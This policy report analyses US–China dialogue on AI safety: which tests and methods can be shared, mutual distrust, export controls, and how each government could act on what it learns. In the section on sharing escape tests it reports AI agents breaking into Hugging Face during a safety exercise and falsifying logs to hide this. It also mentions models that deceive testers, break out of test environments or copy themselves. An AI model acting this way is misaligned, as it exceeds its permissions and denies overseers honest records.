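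*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas where competitors could work together. Its support is not independent of Bucknall and colleagues' analysis, because it cites that analysis and Sören Mindermann and Yoshua Bengio worked on both documents. It also gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information although they compete for the same customers. Rivalry alone therefore need not prevent an exchange, though AI companies may have less reason than aircraft makers to fear a competitor's accident.

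### 25% safer and 2% more capable

Sheehan gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. He thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The example is a good argument against refusing to share any safety work that also improves capabilities. Guest and Williams expect many technical safety insights to do so to some extent, so refusing to share them would exclude much of the useful work.

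It is less clear what the two percentages would measure. Suppose "25% safer" means a quarter fewer serious accidents per hour of use. People may use a safer model more often, or trust it with more important work. If use grew by a third, the number of accidents would return to its old level, because 0.75 × 1.33 is about 1. RAND's example of a driver with better brakes has the same problem.

Reducing accidents would also not stop someone who meant to cause harm. A model that follows instructions more reliably may be less likely to delete a hospital's records by mistake, but also more useful to an army planning a cyberattack. Whether sharing this improvement is worthwhile then depends on whether the US government fears Chinese accidents more than Chinese attacks, which testing the model cannot determine.

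An average gain of 2% could hide a much larger change in one skill. A model might answer only slightly more questions overall but succeed for the first time at the laboratory step that had been stopping a weapon-maker. For a dangerous capability, that first success can matter more than the average gain.

Even with clear definitions, the measurements may be too poor to apply Sheehan's rule. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that developers often discover new abilities only after release. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test measured the 25% safety gain to within 20 percentage points and the 2% capability gain to within five. The technique might make the model 45% safer and 3% less capable, or 5% safer and 7% more capable. The first result would favour sharing the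 technique, and the second keeping it secret.

Sheehan's rule is therefore easier to apply when there is a good reason, apart from the measurements, to expect little spillover. Guest and Williams suggest three areas of research:

- Anomaly detection warns operators when a system behaves strangely or receives unusual input. Like a smoke alarm, it protects the system without making it more powerful.
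- Power aversion aims to keep an AI system from seeking money or influence beyond what its task requires. It may even make the system less capable.
- Multi-agent safety deals with AI systems that interact badly with each other, as trading programs did in the "flash crash" on financial markets in 2010. The research concentrates on what happens between systems and does little to improve each one.

A technique can also be misused without making a model more capable. Filters that block dangerous requests add little to a model's capabilities, but the two governments disagree about what counts as dangerous. Guest and Williams note that Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". A better method for blocking questions about nerve agents might therefore also improve political censorship. Neither of Sheehan's percentages would include that risk.

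Sheehan accepts that some technical exchanges may prove too risky. He suggests that specialists could then discuss their general approach to testing instead of the details of particular tests.

### Why a test is harder to share than a procedure

To test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, testers need difficult questions and correct answers. A weapon-maker could learn from the questions which steps experts consider hardest, and from the answers how to complete them. Bucknall and colleagues warn that working together on tests for biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber skills could give a rival this kind of specialist knowledge.

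Testers also need to get the model's best performance, because a test that underestimates a dangerous skill makes the model seem safer than it is. They may write careful prompts or give the model extra training in the skill. This work, called elicitation, is hard to separate from improving the model. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some models. Similarly, a technique that helps a model break into a practice network during a test might help it break into a real one.

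The score itself can be useful to a rival. A military laboratory that wanted an AI system capable of cyberattacks could train one repeatedly and use the test to see which versions had improved. Guest and Williams add that a country might prefer its rivals not to know how good their own offensive systems are, because uncertainty makes such systems harder to plan with.

A testing procedure contains much less of this knowledge. It might cover who runs the test, how long before release it happens, how much access the testers get and what the company must do if the model fails. A Chinese laboratory could follow these rules with biology questions written by its own experts. But if the questions were too easy, the laboratory could follow the procedure and still release a dangerous model. Without common questions, the two countries would also find it harder to compare results.

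Tests for whether a model can escape human control are somewhat easier to share than tests for weapons skills. Guest and Williams argue that a government could hardly use an AI system against a rival if it had lost control of the system. They concede that the tests may still help developers build better agents. They mention work by METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, on whether a model can copy itself and operate independently.

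Events since 2024 have made it less clear what can be shared safely. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, nearly 700 agents based on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. A realistic test for this kind of escape would also have to measure hacking skills, which a rival could use directly.

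### Where Chinese and English documents agree

Even a subject that is safe to discuss can be unproductive if only one country cares about it. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) looks for shared interests in more than 40 Chinese and English documents on government policy and company rules. It compares the risks they describe and their proposals for governing AI, then excludes subjects that are too sensitive or too closely tied to existing disputes.

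The documents overlapped on system reliability, on the need for transparent algorithms and on involving many kinds of organisations in governing AI. From this and the state of relations between the two countries, Siddiqui and colleagues recommended different subjects for different meetings:

| Who should meet | Recommended subjects |
|---|---|
| Governments | Testing for dangerous capabilities; keeping them from non-state actors |
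| Governments and companies, in standards talks | Reliability, robustness and adversarial testing |
| Companies | Content provenance, or how to trace where a picture or text came from |
| Track II participants | New approaches to safety and governance |

The recommendation for governments seems to conflict with the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues, who judged evaluations riskier than protocols. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both studies. The recommendation and the ratings are compatible if officials start by discussing how each country organises its tests and keep the questions and elicitation techniques secret. Unlike Track II participants, officials can also decide what to declassify.

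The overlap has probably grown since this comparison appeared in January 2025. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express, in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, that version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework names three dangers that also worry American developers: models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or break out of test environments. The framework remains guidance, and Chinese developers have no legal duty to give independent testers ongoing access during training.

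The two sides can use the same words for different aims. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied the dialogue as a fellow at the research centre GovAI, gives the example of Xi's call in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American might take this to mean protecting users, while a Chinese official might mean protecting China's technology industry from foreign threats. Comparing documents can suggest where to start a conversation, but the two sides can only find out whether they mean the same thing by talking.

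### What former negotiators consider feasible

In September 2026, Kimmel published a small survey of seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety. They rated 12 possible topics from 1 to 5, first for feasibility (the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress) and then for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

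Four topics led when Kimmel combined the two ratings:

- the risk that current or near-future models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists
- nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already made a statement

Both groups thought cooperation on the topics was valuable but disagreed about what was possible. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about almost every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

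The gap could mean that the officials know more about how talks with China fail, or that memories of other disputes make them too pessimistic about talks on AI. People who thought unofficial AI talks were hopeless would also be less likely to join them, which would make the Track II group look more optimistic. Kimmel's survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Both groups were so small that one person's answer could change the average substantially. If one participant changed a rating from 1 to 5, the average would rise by almost 0.6 points among the seven officials and almost 0.7 among the six Track II participants. Kimmel found both groups through his professional contacts, and the Track II group through referrals too, so their members may share his outlook. The officials were all American and could only estimate what Chinese negotiators would accept.

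The survey also does not independently confirm Siddiqui and colleagues' results, because Kimmel took some of his topics from their work. The ratings reflect the opinions of 13 informed people, and are better evidence of a disagreement worth investigating than of the exact order of the topics.

The officials were interested in open-source software, where sharing information can be both useful and dangerous. American and Chinese organisations use much of the same software, so both benefit when someone repairs a flaw, but describing the flaw before the repair is ready also helps attackers. Sharing tests for weapons risks, a topic that ranked near the top, poses the same problem. Kimmel proposes a working group that starts with information governments can share with little downside, such as the risks each has seen and what it learned from them, and then moves on to closer technical cooperation.

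### From published methods to model access

The studies support a rough ranking of what specialists can share. The grades below combine the reasons given by Bucknall and colleagues and by Guest and Williams. They apply to unpublished information, except in the first row.

| What specialists share | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods, with explanations | Very low | The rival can already read them, so a meeting adds only understanding |
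| Testing procedures, safety frameworks and incident definitions | Low | They contain mostly common knowledge, and drafters can omit secrets |
| Methods for verifying claims | Low | Both sides can limit what a check reveals, but must watch for hidden flaws |
| Safety methods with little spillover, such as anomaly detection | Low to moderate | They add little power, but details may reveal how a company's models work |
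| Notices about incidents | Moderate | The rival may need the warning, but could learn of a new ability or an open weakness |
| Tests for escaping human control | Moderate | They are hard to use as weapons but could help developers build better agents |
| Methods that make a model both safer and more useful | Moderate to high | The rival can use the improvement for any purpose, including attacks |
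| Tests for biological or cyber skills | High | Questions, answers and elicitation techniques can all help a weapon-maker |
| Access to closed or unreleased models | Very high | The rival may copy abilities, and nobody can take them back |

Whether information is safe to share can depend on timing and detail. A government could warn at once that an AI agent was attacking foreign websites, but wait until the developer had fixed the fault before explaining how the agent had escaped. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA he expects how long the planned incident channel lasts to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

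Model access comes last because a user can learn from a model without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model to imitate another model's answers. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to do this, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation groundless. True or not, the accusation makes American companies less likely to open their best models to Chinese testers, and Anthropic has already refused one Chinese request for access to Mythos.

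Bucknall and colleagues are less worried about joint testing than this grade implies, because they think a partner's abuse of its access would probably be at least partly detected. But detection would not undo the copying of a capability. Running tests in a secure computing environment that hides the questions from the model's owner may be more promising, and early trials suggest this is technically possible. Hiding the questions would reduce the risk of sharing a biological test, though the owner could still use the score as a target.

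Because DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model, American specialists can download it, test it for dangerous biological skills on their own computers and tell the Chinese side what they found without revealing the test questions. Chinese specialists cannot do the same with Mythos, whose weights Anthropic has not released.

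## How far does distrust block the exchange?

Even when specialists know what is safe to share, they may achieve nothing because their governments forbid them to share it or disbelieve what the other side tells them. Such distrust hindered the AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. At the summit near San Francisco six months earlier, Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious about setting up an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. But in Geneva the conversation soon turned to American controls on chip exports.

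### Geneva, May 2024

Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. According to the ministry's account, which Geopolitechs (2024) translated, the delegation also included the state planning commission, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and the agencies that regulate AI. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the Americans. Neither government mentioned anyone from a defence ministry.

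American officials set limits on the Geneva talks in advance. According to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024), they told reporters they wanted an exchange of views on technical risks and no joint statement. They ruled out technical collaboration and said their technology protection policies, which include export controls, were "not up for negotiation". The Commerce Department, which enforces those controls, nevertheless sent officials, so the Chinese side could complain to the department directly but could not expect complaints to change the policies.

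Both delegations described how they saw the risks of AI and what their governments were doing about them. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the US side also raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* points out that Watson did not explain what misuse she meant. The Chinese delegation wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules and protested against American "restrictions and pressure". Neither government's account mentions the other side's criticism.

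Both governments called the discussion constructive. In *Talks open window for cooperation*, Xu and Yang (2024) reported in China Daily that experts saw it as a new platform for learning from each other's experience. Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a bleaker account. They said a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese side dismissed fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The newspaper did not report whether any of the four was Chinese. Their account of high hopes also fits poorly with American officials' attempt to lower expectations at a briefing before the meeting, though the officials may have hoped for more than they told reporters.

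### Why the talks turned to export controls

Karman Lucero of Yale traces the problem to who was in charge. In Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, he writes that the US government sent technology officials who wanted to discuss particular threats. Chinese leaders consider AI too important to leave to technical experts, so they put the Foreign Ministry's America department in charge. That department treated the meeting as mainly about relations with the United States and secondarily about AI. MacCarthy and Schonander also describe a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials.

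The participant lists only partly support this. Several Chinese agencies that regulate AI attended, and Chhabra and Center make policy rather than test models. The mismatch was clearer between the leaders of the two delegations than between their members. MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. Neither government's account mentions military uses, and the American officials who briefed reporters had grouped the talks with civilian efforts on AI safety.

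Ryan Hass of Brookings blames poor preparation. On a Brookings podcast in July 2026, he called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the result. Diplomats can correct this, and they have already started if UDN is right that American and Chinese teams spent part of autumn 2026 settling topics and participants for the next round.

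The two sides disagreed about what mattered most. Lucero reports that many Chinese experts saw the dangers Americans raised as abstract or distant, while export controls were already hurting Chinese AI companies. Chinese officials would therefore have had a reason to bring up chips however carefully the diplomats had planned the meeting.

Chinese commentators blame Washington. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) cites a Reuters report, published the same month, that the Biden administration was drafting plans to limit Chinese access to the most advanced AI models. A Chinese delegate who had read that report might well have wondered why the Americans wanted to discuss those models' dangers. Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, told the newspaper that China's representatives had objected because the United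 States tends to use AI as a weapon to hold China back.

Two weeks after the meeting, the Tsinghua scholars Sun and Zhang (2024) gave a calmer Chinese account in *Keeping the genie bottled*. They noted that the two countries worried about different things. A US advisory committee had listed misuse, economic disruption, interference in democracy and uncontrollable weapons, while the Chinese government stressed national security and social stability. Sun and Zhang counted export controls and American technology alliances among the obstacles but still recommended regular talks, beginning with small projects on shared concerns.

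Indifference in Washington, as well as distrust between the two governments, seems to have delayed a second round of talks after the quarrel in Geneva. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue. They favoured a more hands-off approach to AI and showed little interest. This is Sullivan's account, and he is defending his own policy.

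### China's reasons for suspicion

Sullivan said that Chinese officials "naturally" see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. Lucero found that many Chinese experts on AI governance regarded the American approach as disingenuous, or as a gambit to keep China in second place. Cai Cuihong, the Fudan scholar, favours cooperation on safety, but only on certain terms. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she says that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk-assessment rules written by the United States alone. She also fears that AI security could become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange.

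These fears have some basis. McGuire, who used to make US policy on the subject, wants tighter export controls partly so that China will one day accept limits on its AI. He would keep the controls out of the safety talks, but a Chinese official who reads his argument can still conclude that safety and containment are parts of the same plan. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using the talks to press China to give up open-weight models. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, so Chinese officials would see the pressure as an attempt to weaken their companies.

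Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as unconcerned about powerful AI as its delegates implied. He told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Anthropic's Mythos "to the point of despair", and that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories complain of too little computing power. If he is right, the delegates called the risks academic partly as a negotiating position. They could also have known less about the technology than the engineers did and sincerely believed what they said.

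A new dispute over computing power began in November 2026. The US already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent such chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to limit this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, by a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

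The rule counts linked data centres as one, so a company cannot avoid it by renting a little capacity in many places. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up with forbidden buyers.

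China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule broke understandings between the two presidents. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The timing may not have been a message to Beijing. Chen Hong, a Shanghai scholar who condemned the rule in Global Times, thought it looked hasty and owed much to domestic pressure and rivalry between American departments.

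China's exclusion from Mythos is a third grievance. Organisations in 15 countries could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their software, but Chinese organisations could not. After the Geneva talks, China-US Focus had predicted that US officials might curtail Chinese access to closed American models, and in 2026 they did. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. It later lifted the restriction on Fable 5 but still allows only approved American users to run Mythos 5. The order applies to foreigners in general, so it is weak evidence of hostility to China in particular. Still, Chinese officials hear Americans describe the model's dangers while Chinese specialists are not allowed to examine it.

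China, too, is suspicious of American software. Xiao Qian wrote in *Foreign Policy* in August 2026 that a national vulnerability database had reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and that Alibaba had then banned its staff from using Claude.

### America's reasons for suspicion

Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that US policymakers saw AI as a winner-take-all race and that almost none supported formal talks with China on governing it. Kimmel, the former diplomat, says some in Washington also expect China to give up very little and to use long negotiations to delay changes it does not want.

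The Los Angeles Times reports that people in Washington later concluded that two earlier agreements with China had put American companies at a disadvantage. One set the terms on which China joined the World Trade Organization, and the other came from the Obama administration's negotiations over hacking. The newspaper suggests that talks on AI could follow the same pattern, with China pleading that it is behind and winning concessions. Remler urged the Trump administration to approach such talks with "clear-eyed expectations".

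Events in autumn 2026 give the stalling argument mixed support. US officials put off announcing new tariffs until after the September summit, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, so talks can delay American action. But the prospect of the Shenzhen meeting did not delay the chip rule.

Weak compliance with a 2015 pledge is another reason for doubt. During Xi's state visit that year, the two governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their own companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. An investigator may trace a break-in to a Chinese computer, but proving a violation also requires showing why the hackers did it, and neither government trusts the other to judge that. A promise to run a particular test before releasing a model would be easier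 to check, because it does not depend on anyone's motives.

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which China denies. In April 2026 the White House science office described "industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind, though it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing them. It also said the copiers deliberately remove security protections. If so, the copying is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because dangerous abilities could spread without the original filters.

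Fear of espionage ended the nuclear laboratory exchanges, and it persists. Mint reported that in November 2026 the US government was investigating an executive in the AI chip business for possible smuggling and suspected her of being a Chinese agent. These suspicions are unproven, but they make it harder for an American official to defend a technical meeting with Chinese specialists.

### Barriers between researchers

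Governments can distrust each other while their researchers get on well. Xiao Qian writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet directly. She argues that they need places to compare methods without worrying that an honest technical discussion will make future travel or academic exchange harder, or cause trouble for their employers. These fears concern officials and reputations, and she does not suggest that the researchers expect their foreign colleagues to deceive them.

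Xiao gives no figures, and she also mentions a growing number of Track II dialogues. Kimmel cites a count by Concordia AI of 12 such dialogues between China and the West. Both trends may be real, since well-known professors may receive more invitations while the younger engineers who run the tests have fewer chances to meet. Co-authorship figures might settle the matter. China was the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers in 2017, but that does not show what has happened since.

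Laws in both countries add to the risk. In 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain ties to China's military modernisation from entering the United States. In 2023 China extended its counter-espionage law to documents and data that bear on national security, a category broad enough to worry a researcher who wants to describe how a model failed a hacking test. An American who let a Chinese colleague use Mythos 5 could violate the US government's restriction on the model. The November chip rule is less of an obstacle to small joint experiments, since a few dozen rented chips fall far below its threshold.

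Political pressure can silence people even where no law forbids them to speak. Lucero wrote in 2024 that few Chinese technology executives dared to contradict national policy after the government's crackdown on their industry in 2021 and 2022. He also found American companies increasingly reluctant to be seen working with Chinese ones. The pressure in China may have eased since then. Xiao reports that the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have recently spoken in public about advanced AI and the need to evaluate its safety.

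### When a crisis stops the talks

A dialogue can also end because of an event that has nothing to do with its subject. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Kimmel recalls that both incidents led to a major reduction in contact. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues. It also suspended talks on climate change, even though both countries have an interest in a stable climate.

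Three such crises in the 28 years from 1999 to 2026 is about one every nine years. If they occurred at random at that rate, a ten-year exchange would have roughly a two-in-three chance of being underway during at least one. The estimate is crude, because Kimmel gave examples rather than a full list, and because starting the count with a crisis exaggerates how often they occur. It still suggests that anyone planning a long exchange should expect an interruption.

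Unofficial contacts seem more durable. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began in 2019 and was still running in 2026, despite the Taiwan crisis. Official contacts can also survive a dispute. Three days after the chip rule appeared, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI risks, according to Global Times (2026). It is not known whether the AI round planned for later that month went ahead.

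### Exchange without trust

R. David Edelman, who has taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue for years, said on the podcast that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. He compared it with the Cold War, when American and Soviet officials could discuss their security without trusting each other. Sheehan makes the related argument that confidence in the other side's understanding can substitute for trust in its intentions.

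The argument works where the listener can check the speaker's claims. Xiao mentions a report that an open-source model from Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agent that had got into Hugging Face. If the report is correct, a Chinese product helped solve an American safety problem without any agreement between the governments. Similarly, a laboratory can try a foreign test on its own models even if it distrusts the people who wrote it.

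Mutual interest is less effective at getting people to meet. Xiao herself thinks that official talks need "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and that the main obstacles are political rather than technical. An official who believes that safety is a pretext may never authorise the meeting where specialists could show that it isn't. Mutual interest also doesn't make anyone report failures honestly. A Chinese company that admitted to a serious accident might fear that Washington would use it to justify sanctions, and an American company might fear a ban like Alibaba's.

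### Keeping export controls out of the room

MacCarthy and Schonander, McGuire and Kimmel all want to keep export controls out of the safety talks. The two governments have formally done so. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI in New York in September 2026, according to The Business Times. This leaves the specialists more time to discuss safety than they had in Geneva, where a single day of talks also had to cover a trade dispute.

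The AI safety talks and the chip restrictions are less separate than they look. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's Commerce Ministry places the AI dialogue inside the trade consultations led by He Lifeng and Bessent. Bessent therefore leads the American side of the safety talks, while his Treasury, together with the National Security Council, directed the writing of the newest restrictions, the November chip rule. This arrangement could help by letting Chinese officials protest about chips in the trade sessions and leave the AI sessions to safety. But RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school, judged after Geneva that nobody can fully separate talks on AI from the wider relationship.

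Xiao suggests avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The record shows how hard that would be:

| Talks or summit | American step in the weeks before |
|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Press report of plans to restrict Chinese access to advanced models |
| Beijing, May 2026 | White House memo on the copying of American models |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Three agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying models |
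| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Rule on remote access to chips |

The pattern need not be deliberate, since Washington acts against Chinese technology so often that some step is likely to precede any meeting. For the same reason, Xiao's suggestion would require the United States to give up a good deal. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026 and expected to meet again in December. A one-month pause before each meeting would have ruled out new restrictions for almost four of the nine months from April to December. Americans who suspect China of stalling would take this as confirmation.

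Access to American models is harder to move to another forum because it is part of the safety problem. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep it off the agenda, since offering access is now politically impossible in Washington. Specialists could still compare procedures and test open-weight models, but the Chinese side would have to accept American findings about the most powerful closed models without being able to verify them.

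### A minimum framework

The Chinese scholar Liu Chong has proposed a minimum framework that would survive US-China rivalry. Such a framework could include the measures in Xiao's article. She would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies of each government, then add a joint technical working group that meets regularly. Researchers could meet online or in third countries.

A small framework of this kind would address several of the obstacles. It would not ask either government to limit its AI, so Chinese officials would have less reason to suspect a trap and American officials less reason to worry about broken promises. Regular dates would make meetings less dependent on how the latest summit went. Holding them in third countries would help with visas, but would not ease researchers' fear of being questioned when they return home.

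Working-level contact would not by itself survive a crisis. The two militaries already had an emergency telephone link when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, but when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to use it to reach his Chinese counterpart, the Chinese military did not connect the call. An engineer's call about a runaway AI agent might be easier to accept than a defense secretary's, because answering it would carry less political meaning. But if the agent had already damaged Chinese systems, officials in Beijing might suspect an attack and hesitate to let anyone answer.

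## Who can turn what is learned into practice at home?

Even when one side shares a safety method and the other trusts it, the method still has to reach someone who can use it. In both countries, the people who know most about testing AI have little power over what companies do. The Chinese government can force developers to act where the American government can only ask, but the tests China requires mostly cover the content of a model's output.

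The hypothetical filter described earlier shows the difference. It checks whole conversations instead of single questions, so that users cannot collect instructions for a toxin piece by piece. Suppose a specialist hears about it at a meeting with specialists from the other country and brings the idea home.

### The American route

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would be a natural first choice for putting what is learned into practice in the United States. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently in October 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Asia Society, it has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, and OpenAI, Anthropic,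 Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models.

CAISI's staff could try the filter on one of those models and write guidance for developers, but no company would have to follow it. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists the tasks the Commerce Department gave CAISI in June 2025, including voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of security risks. CAISI cannot block a model's release. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations, so other companies might not hear of a good result.

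The White House and the Treasury have a newer process, which Trump created by executive order on 2 June 2026. According to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. These agencies also decide how capable a model must be before the process applies to it. Developers may then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before release.

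The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a filter against toxin recipes would fall outside this process. A Chinese discovery about how AI agents break into networks would fit better. Few people would need to pass it on, because Bessent leads the talks with China and, as Treasury Secretary, is one of the officials the order makes responsible for the process (Federal Register, 2026). But because the test is classified, American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts little about what they did with the discovery.

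The closest precedent for the filter comes from the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration. Since April 2024 it has assessed Anthropic's models, in a Top Secret setting, for the risk that they could help spread nuclear weapons. The agency, which had the secret knowledge, and the company, which had the model, then developed a classifier, a program that recognises dangerous nuclear requests. The method is now reaching other developers through an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. No law required any of this, and a toxin filter could take the same path if a company wanted it.

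The companies therefore make the most important decision. A developer can add the filter to its product and safety policy without asking any agency, or it can ignore the idea. In September 2026 several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), they are expected to keep internal monitoring teams, commission outside assessments and set up independent board committees to make sure faults are corrected. An assessor who knew about the filter could ask why a company lacked one. The accord is voluntary, though Trump calls it "morally binding".

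State law also places some obligations on developers. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Congress has not passed a broad law on AI, but some states have acted. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The act does not tell them which filters to use, but a company that had written the filter into its framework would have to publish and justify the change if it dropped it.

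This protection may not last. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes a December 2025 order on overriding state AI laws. Pillsbury, another law firm, reported in June 2026 on a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily suspend some of those laws.

The federal government can act forcefully, as it did when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, but no federal rule requires a company to test its models or filter their answers.

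### The Chinese route

In China, the specialist would deal with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a regulator that can refuse permission. Generative AI services must go through its filing system, and developers of the underlying language models must undergo a security assessment.

The assessment is mainly about content. Its requirements come from a 2024 document by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which became a national standard the following year. The document lists 31 risks in five groups: forbidden political and social content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is supposed to refuse. The document also includes an instruction to watch for models that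 might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but no test for these dangers.

Censorship might still give a Chinese company a reason to adopt the filter at once, with the safety benefit as a by-product. A method that catches a toxin recipe requested in pieces could also catch a banned political question asked in pieces, which the company already has to do.

Making the filter compulsory would probably take three steps:

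1. TC260 describes the danger in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is only guidance. Version 2.0 already covers chemical and biological misuse and grades risks by severity.
2. The committee adds a test for split-up requests to a technical standard. Such standards are often formally optional.
3. The CAC checks for the filter when it assesses a model. A company that ignored the standard would then risk being unable to launch its service.

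Sheehan writes that Chinese regulators first used their system to control information online and later extended it to require labels on AI-generated content and set strict rules for companion chatbots, and that safeguards on agents are now emerging. Nobody can be sure that they will extend it to weapons risks, which threaten the government's control of information less directly.

The other ministries have supporting roles. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, so it could promote the filter among manufacturers and software companies. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and could pay for a trial.

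Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, looser than CAISI, and does not test models itself, though some members do, including Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025, which would make its attendance at official talks awkward. The association could publicize the filter but could not require anyone to use it.

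Even the compulsory steps leave gaps. China's rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, so a company that uses a model only internally does not have to register it. Users can also remove the filter from an open-weight model.

### Expertise without authority

The Asia Society calls the underlying problem the "expertise-authority gap". It identifies five functions that a government needs in order to act on talks about frontier AI, and finds them scattered in both countries:

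| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
| Security review | NSA and cybersecurity agencies | State security and public security ministries |
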